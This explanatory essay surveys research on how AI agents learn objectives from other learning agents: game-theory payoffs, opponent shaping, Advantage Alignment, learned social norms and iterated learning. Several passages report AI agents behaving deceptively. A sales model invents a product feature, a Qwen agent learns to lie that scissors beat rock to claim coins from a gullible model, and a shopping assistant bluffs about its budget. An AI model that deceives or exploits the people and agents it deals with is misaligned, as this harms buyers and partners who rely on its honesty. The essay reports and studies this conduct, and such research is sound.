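Changing the audience could show whether a model has learned a goal or only a style. In one example from the study, the trained model claimed that a watch case was made of soft silicone, which the product description didn't mention. A researcher could tell the model that the next customer checks every claim and returns anything that doesn't match its description. A model that pursues sales should leave out the silicone, while a model that has only learned a winning style would probably keep it. If the model still left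 out true but unpersuasive details when the researcher rewarded it for completeness, that would be evidence that it pursues a goal even when that loses it reward.

El and Zou point out that if people let AI assistants do their shopping, a seller's model trained on simulated customers will have trained on the kind of buyer it later faces. Their simulated customers never changed, however. If a shopping assistant learned to ignore claims missing from the product description, the invented silicone would no longer help sales, and the same reward for sales would then favour a different kind of pitch.

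## Training alongside other learning agents

The buying and selling agents in a real market may all keep learning, unlike El and Zou's simulated customers. Each agent's best behaviour then depends on how the others change. Researchers mostly study this in small games, where they know exactly what every outcome is worth to each agent.

### Why two naive learners stop cooperating

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. An assistant and a seller's agent face a similar situation when each can either bluff or be honest about the price it would accept.

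Suppose the partner cooperates with probability q, whatever the agent does. Cooperating then earns 3q on average, while defecting earns 5q + (1 − q), or 1 + 4q. The gain from cooperating is

3q − (1 + 4q) = −(1 + q)

which is negative for every q. Cooperating costs the agent 1 point against a partner that always defects and 2 points against one that always cooperates.

A naive learner improves its own reward while treating the other agents as a fixed part of the environment. If two naive learners each cooperate 90 percent of the time, both average 2.89 points. Either one could gain 0.19 by cooperating only 80 percent of the time if the other stayed at 90. But both drop to 80 percent, so each averages 2.76, a loss of 0.13. Defecting still looks better to each, so they continue until both always defect and earn 1 point each.

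### How memory makes cooperation possible

The calculation changes if the players meet repeatedly and remember earlier rounds, because the partner's next move can then depend on the agent's last one. Suppose that cooperating now raises the probability that the partner cooperates in the next round by r. If the agent also plans to cooperate in that round, the partner's cooperation is worth 3 points to it. With a discount factor γ, which sets how much a point in the next round counts compared with a point now, cooperating pays if

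3γr > 1 + q

The best-known responsive strategy is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Against a tit-for-tat player that is currently cooperating, r and q are both 1, so cooperating is the better choice if γ is above 2/3. With γ = 0.9 and no fixed end to the game, an agent that always cooperates with tit-for-tat earns a discounted total of 30, while one that always defects earns 14.

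A weaker response isn't enough. If r is 0.5, the left side is 1.35, less than the 2 the agent gains by defecting against a steady cooperator. If the partner always defects, r is 0 and the agent should defect too. Repetition therefore makes mutual cooperation stable, but mutual defection remains stable too, and which one the agents reach depends on how they learn.

A naive learner can discover that a fixed tit-for-tat player punishes defection, but it ignores how its own behaviour affects the strategy that a learning partner will adopt.

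### Language models under naive training

Language models might do better than small networks trained from scratch, since they have already learned human norms of cooperation. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, using Qwen, Llama and Gemma models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. Each model played ten-round games against itself and was trained through reinforcement learning with GRPO to increase its own reward.

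One game was the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs above. The researchers called the actions A and B and didn't name the game, so that the models couldn't simply recall advice about it. In another, Split No-Comm, two agents divided hats, books and balls without talking. Each agent valued a type of item at either 1 or 10 points, and both knew all the values.

The third game, Trust-and-Split, added conversation. Each agent received a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. The agent with the winning hand valued each of ten coins at 10 points, and the other valued each at 1. Both sent a message and then asked for a number of coins. If they asked for more than ten in total, the game divided the coins in proportion to their requests.

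If both agents ask for all ten coins, each gets five. Five coins are worth 50 points to the agent with the winning hand and 5 to the other, an average of 27.5 per agent. If the agent with the losing hand asks for nothing, the other gets all ten coins, worth 100 points, an average of 50 per agent. Since each agent expects to hold the winning hand half the time, both do better over many rounds if the one with the losing hand asks for nothing.

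Naive training ended in greedy play for every model family in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, all the models started out partly cooperative and then drifted towards defection. In the other two games, Qwen models at first improved on greedy play but later fell back to it. In Trust-and-Split, the trained agents honestly told each other which hand they held but still asked for all the coins.

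*Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs* (2025) found a similar shift in games played only once. Fine-tuning made models much more likely to choose a Nash equilibrium, a combination of moves in which neither player can gain by changing only their own move. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the only Nash equilibrium is mutual defection.

### Learning that anticipates the partner's learning

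Opponent shaping is learning that takes into account how an agent's actions change what other agents learn. Its first form was LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), which Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2018. If V₁(θ₁, θ₂) is the agent's expected reward when the two players have parameters θ₁ and θ₂, a naive learner adjusts θ₁ to increase this quantity with θ₂ held fixed. LOLA adjusts it to increase

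V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂)

where Δθ₂ is the learning step that the partner is about to take. Because that step depends on how the agent plays, an agent can gain by making cooperation rewarding for its partner. Two LOLA agents in the repeated prisoner's dilemma learned tit-for-tat. However, the method has to know the partner's learning rule and looks only one step ahead. Its computing cost also grows with the square of the number of parameters, which rules it out for language models.

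Later methods let the agent discover through trial and error how its partner learns. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) did this with two copies of Gemma 2 2B. One copy, the naive learner, updated its parameters after every 20-round game. The other, the shaper, received a running count of past outcomes and updated only after five games, to increase its total reward over all of them. The shaper could therefore benefit from a move that lost points in one game but changed how the naive learner played the next.

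When two naive learners played the prisoner's dilemma, each ended up with 1.00 point per round. When a shaper played a naive learner, the shaper averaged 3.96 points and the learner 0.10, far less than the learner could have earned by always defecting. The shaper reduced its cooperation early in training, held it steady for a while to keep the learner cooperating, then withdrew most of the rest. Giving an agent extra information about past moves, without the longer view of its reward, did not produce this result.

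Shaping can also help both players. When the researchers raised the shaper's payoff for mutual cooperation above all its other payoffs, every run ended in mutual cooperation, and the naive learner earned 2.86 under its original payoffs.

### What Advantage Alignment rewards

Piche and colleagues wanted agents that cooperate without being easy to exploit, and adapted a method called Advantage Alignment (Duque and colleagues, 2025). An advantage is the difference between the reward that follows an action and the average reward in comparable games. Ordinary reinforcement learning makes an action more probable if its advantage is positive. Advantage Alignment replaces the agent's advantage A_t in round t with

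A_t + βγ · B_t · Σ γ^(t−k) A_k

where B_t is the partner's advantage in the same round, the sum covers all earlier rounds k, and β sets the strength of the added term. The sum is positive if the agent has recently done well. In that case, the term rewards actions that benefit the partner. If the agent has done badly, the term rewards actions that harm the partner.

In an example with β = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the settings for the prisoner's dilemma, the partner cooperates in round 1 and gives the agent an advantage of 2. The sum in round 2 is then 0.9 × 2, or 1.8. If cooperating in round 2 has an advantage of −1 for the agent and 3 for the partner, the added term is 0.45 × 3 × 1.8, or 2.43. The total is 1.43, so training makes cooperation more likely. If the partner had defected in round 1 and given the agent an advantage of −2, the added term would be −2.43 and the total −3.43, so training would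 make cooperation less likely.

This rule follows from the agent's interest in its own reward. The method assumes that the more reward an action brings the partner, the more often the partner chooses it. If the partner makes a move that helps the agent, and the agent then treats the partner well, that move becomes more rewarding for the partner, so the partner repeats it.

The approximation can fail if β is too large. The added term can then dominate training, and agents can increase it by doing badly themselves, because two negative advantages multiply to a positive number. The researchers therefore used the smallest β that reliably prevented greedy play.

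### Agents that cooperate and retaliate

The researchers trained Qwen 2.5 7B with Advantage Alignment against a mixture of its current and earlier versions. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents cooperated with copies of themselves and with a player that always cooperated. Against a player that always defected, they lost the first round and then defected too.

In Trust-and-Split, the researchers compared them with two other kinds of trained agent. One was the naive learner. The other trained on the sum of both players' rewards, which changes the payoff itself:

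| Reward used in training | Points per round against itself | Points per round against a naive agent |
|---|---|---|
| Own reward (naive) | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Sum of both players' rewards | 49.9 | 17.5 |
| Own reward with Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 |

Agents trained on the summed reward came close to the maximum of 50 with each other, but naive agents exploited them and earned 50.6. Naive agents earned only 30.0 against Advantage Alignment agents.

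Two of the eight training runs ended in greedy play, so the other six must have averaged about 46, compared with 41.6 across all eight. The researchers link the failed runs to unstable training, in which the models' language also deteriorated. When they tried the method on Olmo 3 7B with the same settings, all three runs broke down, so the evidence for the method comes from one model family.

They also removed parts of the method one at a time, with three runs for each version:

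| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.96 | 111.4 | 41.3 |
| No Advantage Alignment term | 1.0 | 83.5 | 29.0 |
| No earlier versions as partners | 2.84 | 82.7 | 42.1 |
| No comparison of games with the same random events | 2.96 | 108.3 | 27.0 |

Greedy play earns about 82.5 in Split No-Comm. The added term mattered in every game, but each of the other parts was essential in only one game. The method also needs access to the partner's rewards during training, and a company whose agent bargains with a competitor's agent would not normally have that access.

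### A naive learner against a fixed partner

In another test, a naive Qwen agent trained on Trust-and-Split against OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, whose parameters stayed fixed and which used little reasoning. After about 50 training steps, the Qwen agent began to exploit its opponent. In some games, it claimed that scissors beat rock, and that it therefore valued the coins more and should get most of them. GPT-OSS-120B accepted this and used its reasoning for arithmetic. In a single run against GPT-5 nano, another OpenAI model, the Qwen agent also learned to exploit its opponent, after about 150 steps.

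The researchers then replaced the partner with a fixed Advantage Alignment agent. The naive learner could not exploit it and learned to cooperate, because this partner punished greed and rewarded a return to fair play.

The learning algorithm, game and payoffs were the same throughout. The naive learner became greedy but stayed honest about its hand when it played against copies of itself. It learned to lie to a gullible partner and to share with one that retaliated. Naive learning goes wrong in self-play because it assumes that the partner is fixed, but this assumption was true of the gullible and retaliating partners.

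### Cooperation from a varied set of partners

Shaping doesn't always need a special term in the update. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) used ordinary reinforcement learning to train small sequence models, much simpler than language models, on the prisoner's dilemma. Each agent played half its games against another learner and half against simple programs whose probability of cooperating depended on the previous round and varied from program to program. The agents weren't told which kind of partner they had.

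These agents learned to cooperate with each other. But when they trained only against another learner, or when the researchers told them who their partner was, they ended up defecting against each other.

The researchers traced the cause in separate experiments. An agent trained only against the programs learned to work out its partner's strategy during a game and play the best response to it. They then froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned extortion, in which a player cooperates just often enough to make cooperation its partner's best response, but defects often enough to keep the larger share. Finally, they trained two extorting agents against each other. Each pushed the other towards cooperation, first within a game and then, with more training, in their learned strategies.

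An agent that adapts during a game can therefore be a naive learner on a short timescale and a shaper on a long one. Language models also adapt to what they read in a conversation, so training them with many different partners could have a similar effect, but this experiment didn't include language models.

### Prompted models in similar games

Experiments that only prompt a model show how it plays a game before such training. In Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote complete strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. When not told to be aggressive or cooperative, the models mostly wrote strategies that resembled tit-for-tat. With the simplest prompt and no random errors, the strategies averaged 2.98 to 2.99 points against each other, close to full cooperation.

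But this cooperation can break down during a long interaction. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had seven models play four games for up to 500 rounds. In 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation fell as the models saw more of the history. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 92 percent of rounds when it saw the last two rounds, and in 21 percent when it saw the last 80. Replacing the real history with an invented cooperative one largely restored cooperation.

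Bad behaviour also appears without further training. Li (2026), in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, studied 2,583 emails between models running competing vending businesses in a simulation. A classifier labelled 12.6 percent of the emails misaligned. *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026) found that models showed more antisocial traits after competitive games than before. Because a hostile history can produce the same behaviour in an unchanged model, tests of whether training changed an agent's objective should use a fresh conversation.

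### A new objective or a new strategy

An agent's strategy is how it pursues its objective, given the other agents around it. To tell a changed strategy from a changed objective, we can keep the payoffs the same and change the partner. An agent whose objective is its own payoff should adjust, if it can, when its old behaviour no longer earns a good payoff. An agent that values fairness should remain fair even to a partner that never retaliates.

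By this test, Advantage Alignment doesn't seem to produce agents that value fairness. When paired with the unconditionally cooperative agents, its agents earned 44.9 points to their partners' 37.1 in Trust-and-Split, and 134 to 102.7 in Split No-Comm. They cooperated less when greed had no consequences, as we would expect from agents that pursue their own reward.

The agents trained on the summed reward lost heavily to naive agents, but the two players together earned 68.1 points, compared with 55 when two naive agents met. This fits an objective of increasing the total. It could also be a habit, because these agents had trained only with cooperative partners and may not have learned any other way to play.

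The naive agents are harder to interpret. A naive agent that had finished training kept asking for too much against an Advantage Alignment agent and earned 30.0 points. But a naive learner that trained against such an agent learned to cooperate, so asking for too much wasn't the best available strategy. The finished agent had so far learned something narrower than "maximise my payoff", perhaps "ask for all the coins". The naive learner that earned 0.10 against a shaper had also learned something narrower than that goal. It was still rewarded with the ordinary prisoner's dilemma payoff, but its choices mostly benefited its partner.

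Such learned aims can become quite specific. In OpenAI's 2019 hide-and-seek experiment, the reward depended only on whether the hiders stayed out of the seekers' sight. Hiders learned to build shelters from boxes, seekers learned to climb over the walls with ramps, and hiders then learned to lock the ramps in place before the seekers could use them. Locking ramps was a sub-goal, useful only because the seekers had learned to use ramps. If hiders still locked ramps in a game without seekers, and gave up other rewards to do so, locking ramps would have become a goal of its own.

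Finding out requires putting trained agents in unfamiliar situations. Piche and colleagues changed the partners but kept each agent in the game on which it had trained, and Garcia Segura and colleagues trained a separate pair of agents for each game. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a more demanding test. Contestants built agents around a language model without knowing the final scenarios, which included bargaining and collective action. Each agent played both as part of a majority and as a lone visitor among unfamiliar partners. The agents were prompted rather than trained, and the contest found large gaps in persuasion and the enforcement of norms, but the same design would suit trained agents.

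The studies that do test trained models in other games changed other things besides the training partners. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, trained Gemma 2 2B on the repeated prisoner's dilemma with either its own payoff or an added moral reward. Some of the moral strategies carried over to other simple games. *MoralReason* (2025) objects that the training and test games were too similar to prove that the model had generalised. A model could pass such a test without any moral disposition if it had learned to choose the cooperative-looking cell of a payoff table.

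*Pedagogical Games* trained language models with moral rewards on purely numerical games, then tested them in interactive environments with quite different content. Harmful actions fell by up to 35 percent. The effect appeared only after training on repeated public goods games, in which players contribute to a shared pot, and only if the difficulty of the games suited the model. Training on two-player reciprocity games, such as the prisoner's dilemma, did not transfer.

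*The Memory Curse* reports a similar result from fine-tuning Mistral 7B on examples of reasoning from a public goods game, selected for attention to long-term consequences. Fine-tuning raised the model's cooperation rate by 15 to 79 percentage points across that game and three others when it could see 80 rounds of history. The cooperative action had a different label in the other games, so the model hadn't just memorised which option to pick. However, 98 percent of the selected examples ended in cooperation, and the model learned by imitating them, with no partner learning alongside it.

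The transfer results are evidence of behavioural dispositions, but they come from training with moral rewards or selected examples. In the experiments that left the agent's own payoff unchanged, the other learners changed its strategy, sometimes so much that it no longer served that payoff. It is still unknown whether a strategy learned this way can become an objective, which would require it to appear in unfamiliar games and persist when it costs the agent reward. *Pedagogical Games* gives reason to doubt that two-player games alone would be enough, since they failed to produce a general disposition even when the reward was designed to teach one.

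## Norms and internal rewards learned from other agents' reactions

In the games above, learning partners changed which strategy paid best, but the rule for calculating each agent's reward stayed the same. Other agents can also change the reward itself. A common form is

total reward = environment reward + w × intrinsic reward

The environment reward comes from the task, such as a point for each apple an agent picks. The agent computes the intrinsic reward internally, and this reward is weighted by w. Suppose an agent can either pick one apple or clean a river, which would let four other agents pick one more apple each. If the intrinsic reward is 0.3 for every apple another agent picks and w is 1, cleaning earns 1.2 and picking earns 1, so training favours cleaning. If w is 0.5, cleaning earns only 0.6, so training favours picking.

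An agent trained on this sum could come to value something the task never rewarded, so this route comes closest to giving it a new objective in the strict sense. But adding a term to the reward doesn't necessarily make it the agent's objective, because the agent may learn a narrower habit, like the naive agents that kept asking for all the coins.

Researchers developed the idea from about 2018 to 2022 in small simulated worlds, with neural networks far simpler than language models.

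### Preferences selected by evolution

*Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2018) used evolution to select the agents' intrinsic reward. The agents played two games in groups of five. In Cleanup, apples grow more slowly as waste builds up in a distant body of water, and eventually stop growing. Cleaning earns no reward, so each agent does best if the others clean. In Harvest, apples grow back only near other apples, so agents that pick too quickly destroy the supply.

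Each agent had a policy network, which chose actions based on the agent's observations, and a reward network. The reward network received a running total of each of the five players' recent environment rewards, in which an apple counted half as much after 27 steps, and turned these totals into an intrinsic reward. Its own weights set the scale of that reward, so there was no separate scaling factor w. Reinforcement learning updated the policy network to increase the sum of the environment and intrinsic rewards. The reward network changed only through evolution, which copied successful networks with small random changes.

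The results depended on whose reward evolution selected for. When each agent had its own reward network, selected for that agent's own environment reward, groups did no better in Cleanup than a baseline without any intrinsic reward, and both ended near zero. A network that makes an agent value other agents' apples tends to leave that agent with fewer apples of its own, so evolution selects against it. In another version, all five players in a game shared one reward network, selected for the group's total reward. These groups did much better than the baseline in both games, and about as well as agents with a hand-designed intrinsic reward. Separate reward networks also worked if cooperative agents played only with each other.

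The evolved preferences differed between games. Wang and colleagues interpret the final weights in Cleanup as rewarding an agent when others earn rewards. In Harvest, the network's two output weights had opposite signs, which suggests a more complex preference, perhaps one that also discourages taking too many apples.

An agent that stops picking apples to clean gives up environment reward over many steps, which resembles pursuing a goal. But cleaning also makes apples grow for the agent itself, and the agents were tested only in the game they trained on. A stronger test would put a trained agent in a world where its cleaning helps only others.

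### Agents that pay each other

In *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2020) replaced the intrinsic reward with rewards given by other agents. An agent's total reward was its environment reward plus everything the others gave it. Agents could not penalise each other.

Each agent had a policy and a separate incentive function, which took the agent's surroundings and the others' actions as input and set how much reward to give each of them. Recipients first updated their policies on their total reward, including these incentives. All the agents then played again, and each adjusted its incentive function to increase its own environment reward in the new game, minus a penalty for the rewards it had given. This is a form of opponent shaping, because each agent takes into account how its incentives affect what the others learn.

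The prisoner's dilemma shows why this can work. In this version, both players get −1 if they cooperate and −2 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 0 and a lone cooperator −3. Whatever the partner does, cooperating costs an agent 1 point and gives the partner 2. If the partner pays c for cooperation and d for defection, the agent's gain from cooperating is

c − d − 1

The agent therefore learns to cooperate once c exceeds d by more than 1. Its partner gains 2 points from this cooperation, so the partner learns to raise c and lower d. Yang and colleagues prove that two such agents end up cooperating, and in their experiments, pairs came close to the best joint result. Both the proof and these experiments assumed that giving a reward took no points from the giver. An agent that had to give 1.5 of its own points would still come out 0.5 ahead, so it could still have an incentive to give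 rewards, but the proof doesn't cover that case. When an agent that could give rewards met an ordinary learner, it rewarded the learner for cooperating and defected itself.

In another game, an agent earns 10 points by leaving through a door, but only if another agent gives up 1 point to pull a lever. Pairs of reward-giving agents came close to the maximum total of 9 points, while ordinary reinforcement learners ended with negative totals. Agents for which giving a reward was just another action succeeded only in some runs. A reward given to another agent changes that agent's behaviour in later games, but ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action only with rewards from the same game.

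In a two-player version of Cleanup, one agent learned to clean while the other picked nearly all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. Together they collected more than ordinary learners, and almost as much as a pair trained centrally on their joint reward.

The cleaner seems to work more for the other agent's rewards than from a preference for clean water. In one run, a cleaner that had worked consistently stopped for a while, which Yang and colleagues link to rewards for the wrong actions. The rewarding agent's incentive function also changed as the cleaner's behaviour changed. Earlier in training, it gave much larger rewards for successful cleaning than for attempts that missed the waste. Later, it rewarded misses too, probably because the cleaner had become so reliable that the distinction no longer mattered.

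### Learning what the group punishes

A social norm is a pattern of behaviour that a group upholds through sanctions, meaning acts of approval or disapproval. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) built agents that learn a norm by observing whom the group punishes.

Agents punished each other with a beam. Whenever one agent had another in range, every agent in the group received a record of what the first agent saw and whether it fired. Each agent used these records to train a classifier, a network that predicts whether the group would punish what the agent currently sees. The intrinsic reward depended on the prediction:

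| Agent's action | Classifier's prediction | Intrinsic reward |
|---|---|---|
| Fires | Group would punish | +a |
| Fires | Group would not punish | −b |
| Does not fire | Either | 0 |

In the main experiments, b was twice a. The agents had no intrinsic reward for following the norm themselves, but they had a reason to avoid punishment. A first hit froze the target for 25 steps, and a second hit soon afterwards took 10 points from it.

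In one game, 16 agents could plant berries of three colours. Each colour grew faster the more of the field it covered, so the group did best by planting only one colour. Half the agents got twice as much reward from red berries, and the other half from green. None preferred blue, and all preferred eating to planting. An agent took on the colour it had last planted and could turn grey after eating, which made free riders easy to spot.

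The baseline agents used the same learning algorithm without the classifier and the intrinsic reward. Compared with them, the norm-learning agents concentrated more on a single colour and earned more reward as a group, even after subtracting the reward lost to punishment. They punished about as often as the baseline agents, so the improvement came from their choice of whom to punish. In a version of Cleanup, agents that learned only from sanctions they witnessed themselves also beat the baseline, but by less.

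The choice of colour depended on chance patterns in early behaviour, which the classifiers learned and the intrinsic reward then reinforced. Some groups settled on blue, although every agent preferred one of the other colours.

### How a pointless rule can help

The same mechanism can support rules with no practical purpose, and these may help agents learn useful ones. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) studied this in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, using agents that had no intrinsic reward. Other agents affected their reward only by punishing them.

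The agents collected 24 types of berry, each worth 4 points. One type was poisonous, but the poison took effect only after 100 steps, when it cut the value of every later berry to 1 point. By then the agent had eaten so many other berries that it was hard to learn which type was poisonous.

In some groups, eating the poisonous berry marked an agent in a colour that only the others could see. An agent lost 35 points when punished, whether or not it was marked. The punisher gained 15 points if the target was marked and lost 20 if it was not. In a third set of groups, a harmless type of berry also triggered the mark. Each agent saw its surroundings as an image, and reinforcement learning updated its policy based on the points it gained and lost.

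Groups without any rule never learned to avoid the poison. Groups with both rules spent less time poisoned than groups with only the useful one. They also earned more in total, but only in the middle of training, and the difference was statistically significant in the third and fourth tenths of training after correction for multiple comparisons. The version published in 2022, *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, claims more broadly that the extra rule improves overall returns.

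The likely reason is that a second forbidden berry gives agents more marked targets to practice on. Agents have to learn to aim at marked agents before any agent can learn that eating some berries leads to punishment. Some groups with only the useful rule later relapsed into punishing unmarked agents, while groups with both rules did not. The extra rule also has a drawback, since each correct punishment lowers the group's combined score by 20 points, the value of five berries.

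*Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (2018) presents an earlier mathematical model in which groups with more silly rules earn more if the rules cost nothing. Silly rules give members more chances to see whether their group still enforces its rules, including the ones that matter.

### How much the designers decided

One objection is that these agents only fill in details of objectives their designers wrote, rather than forming their own. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the reward network had 14 adjustable numbers, and its only inputs were the players' rewards, so it could make an agent generous or envious but couldn't give it a preference for blue berries. The designers also had evolution select for the group's total reward, and without that selection random groups cooperated little or not at all. Köster and colleagues wrote the rules themselves and made the environment reward agents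 for enforcing them.

The objection is weaker against the work of Vinitsky and colleagues, who gave their agents a motive to punish what the group punishes but did not specify the norm. Some groups enforced blue although neither the designers nor the agents' own tastes favoured it. But the classifier's input was a single image, so the norms had to concern something visible in one, such as an agent's colour.

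If an agent's choices reliably favor an objective, the agent has that objective even if designers partly specified it. The objection therefore limits what the experiments show, but it doesn't show that these agents lack objectives. Other agents selected one objective from a range the designers had set, much as an AI judge's labels determine what a reward model scores highly but not how training uses those scores. The experiments don't show a group creating a kind of motive that its designers had left out.

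### Sanctions among language models

A language model can react to disapproval without an extra reward term, because a complaint can change its behaviour like any other message it reads. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) defines a sanction as information from others that makes the more likely of two actions the less likely one. For example, a shopping assistant might bluff about its budget 60 percent of the time, drop to 30 percent after a seller's agent objects, and return to 60 percent in a new conversation.

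Few studies have tested whether language models learn norms from their peers, and the results so far are discouraging. *NormGym* (2026) placed language-model agents in communities with unfamiliar norms. The agents learned from their own violations but not from watching others break or follow the norms. Vinitsky and colleagues' agents, by contrast, relied on watching others. Learning to predict which actions were permissible helped somewhat, but training did little to improve learning from others' behaviour.

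Peer punishment can also fail to make language models contribute more to a group. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) compared simulated players with people in a public goods game. When players could pay to punish each other, people's contributions in the final round rose by about 12 tokens, the game's currency, while the models' contributions fell by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens, depending on the model's size. Models that contributed more attracted more punishment, which removed the incentive to contribute. The models also showed almost no tendency to retaliate, since the punishment a model received in one round barely predicted how much it punished others in the next.

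In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) state the norms in each agent's prompt and let agents report each other. In the simplest version, the system removes every reported agent, which then earns nothing more. This design tests whether agents follow a norm they already know, not whether they can learn one from sanctions.

### What happens when sanctions stop

Suppose bluffing saves a shopping assistant $3, and sellers that catch it refuse further business worth $20. If they catch it with probability p, an assistant that only wants to save money should stay honest while

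20p > 3

or when p is above 15 percent. An assistant with an internal cost of more than $3 for bluffing would be honest at any p. As long as sellers catch 30 percent of bluffs, the two assistants behave identically. If sellers stop checking, the first should start to bluff and the second should not. *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance*, a work on human norms, suggests measuring intrinsic motivation in a similar way, by how much compliance depends on outside rewards.

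A sanction is both evidence that a norm exists and a reason to comply, so stopping sanctions removes information as well as a motive. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024) distinguishes these two roles. Its agents inferred norms from how others behaved and kept following them without any sanctions. But the model assumes that breaking a norm carries an internal cost, so the result shows that such a cost can sustain a norm, not whether sanctions could create that cost.

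No published experiment appears to have trained agents under peer sanctions, removed the sanctions and then measured whether the agents still complied. The study of public goods games compared games with and without punishment, but this can't show whether compliance outlasts punishment, because the players without punishment never learned under it.

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) comes closer in its design. In each round, language models choose between a group whose members can reward or punish each other and a group without sanctions. A model could leave the first group and keep contributing in the second. But the models that leave may be those least inclined to contribute, so their later contributions would not isolate the effect of removing sanctions.

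Vinitsky and colleagues found indirect evidence that a learned norm can be fragile. They normally stopped training the classifiers after 50 million steps, but when they let training continue, the group's reward rose early and then quickly declined. Once nearly everyone complied, the classifiers may no longer have had violations to learn from and may have forgotten which behaviour to punish. Or they may have learned from stray punishments of cooperative agents. The researchers couldn't tell which explanation was right. The agents could also still punish each other throughout, so the experiment didn't test whether the norm would last without punishment.

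Köster and colleagues' harmless berry would suit a test of whether agents pursue avoidance as a goal in itself. It is worth as much as any other, so apart from the effort of telling berries apart, punishment is the only reason to avoid it. A researcher could disable the punishment beam after training, but continued avoidance would prove little at first, since an agent that never tries the berry can't discover that eating it has become safe. The researcher would need to let the agents keep learning and often make the forbidden berry the only one within reach, so that each refusal means giving up 4 points. If agents still refused the berry after eating it several times without punishment, and a control group that had never had the rule ate it, that would be evidence of such a goal.

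The original agents would probably fail this test, because nothing in their reward would sustain the avoidance. If the beam still fired but no longer did any harm, the formula predicts that Vinitsky and colleagues' agents would keep firing at violators, since they have an intrinsic reward for that, but would have little reason to follow the norm themselves.

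## One model line retrained on its own selected outputs

A developer can also train each new version of a model on the previous version's text. Over many generations, a slight preference can grow or fade. If nobody selects among the outputs, successive versions drift towards whatever the models are already inclined to learn. When people or models choose which outputs to keep, the drift is towards what those selectors favour.

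### Copying without selection

In iterated learning, each learner learns from data the previous learner produced, then produces data for the next. Researchers developed the idea to explain how human languages change. In *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, Griffiths and Kalish (2007) worked out what happens when every learner follows Bayes' rule.

All the learners share a prior, which gives each hypothesis h a probability before any data arrive. Data d turn it into a posterior probability:

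P(h | d) = P(d | h) · P(h) / P(d)

Each learner samples a hypothesis from its posterior and uses it to produce data for the next learner. Griffiths and Kalish proved that the probability of picking a hypothesis converges to its prior probability, whatever the first learner believed. The only condition is that noise or ambiguity in the data leaves some chance of learners moving between hypotheses.

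Suppose a shopping assistant has one of two habits, favouring Brand A or favouring Brand B, and recommends its favourite 80 percent of the time. Each new assistant learns from a single recommendation by its predecessor, and its prior is 0.7 for habit A and 0.3 for habit B. A recommendation of Brand A raises the probability of habit A to 0.56/0.62, or 0.90. A recommendation of Brand B lowers it to 0.14/0.38, or 0.37. If the first assistant favours B, the probability that the next one favours A is

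0.2 × 0.90 + 0.8 × 0.37 = 0.48

In the following generations it is 0.63, 0.68, 0.69 and then 0.70, where it stays. The prior affects every generation, while the first assistant's habit counts as evidence only once. Passing on more recommendations each generation would slow the convergence but not change the final value. The 0.70 is an average over many such lines, and any single line keeps switching between the two habits.

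These learners end up with the preference they were built with. That preference can grow stronger if each learner instead adopts the most likely hypothesis, but it doesn't in the example above. Each assistant would copy the brand it saw, because the probability of A is above one half after seeing A (0.90) and below one half after seeing B (0.37). The lines would then split evenly between A and B.

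Amplification needs data that fit both habits. Suppose that in half of all conversations only one brand is in stock, so the recommendation reveals nothing about the assistant's habit. After such a conversation, the next assistant relies on its prior and adopts A. It then moves from B to A with probability 0.6 and from A to B with probability 0.1, so in the long run 0.6/0.7, or 86 percent, of assistants favour A. Any prior between 0.5 and 0.8 would give the same figure, even a prior of 0.51 for A. If the assistants recommended their favourite less than 70 percent of the time, a single recommendation could not outweigh the prior of 0.7, and every assistant after the first would favour A.

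So we can't infer how strong a model's original leaning was from how completely its line ends up following it. *Simplicity and Specificity in Language* makes this point about human languages, where a weak learning bias may be enough to produce a feature that nearly every language shares.

It is unclear which kind of learner a language model resembles. Griffiths and Kalish note that we can interpret gradient descent as a search for the most likely hypothesis. But a language model might instead do something close to averaging its predictions over all hypotheses, which in the long run produces the same data as picking a hypothesis at random.

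### Chains of language models

Ren, Guo and colleagues argued in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* (2024) that language models behave like learners that adopt the most likely hypothesis. They concluded that a model line should converge on a peak of the prior among the hypotheses that pass the line's checks. The even split in the example above shows that this doesn't always hold, but their experiments with models of that time mostly fit the prediction.

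In one experiment, a model had to work out which of five objects turned on a light. It inferred a rule from a few examples and wrote new examples, from which another copy of the model inferred a rule, and so on. Over the generations, the models' probabilities concentrated almost entirely on one of the 243 possible rules.

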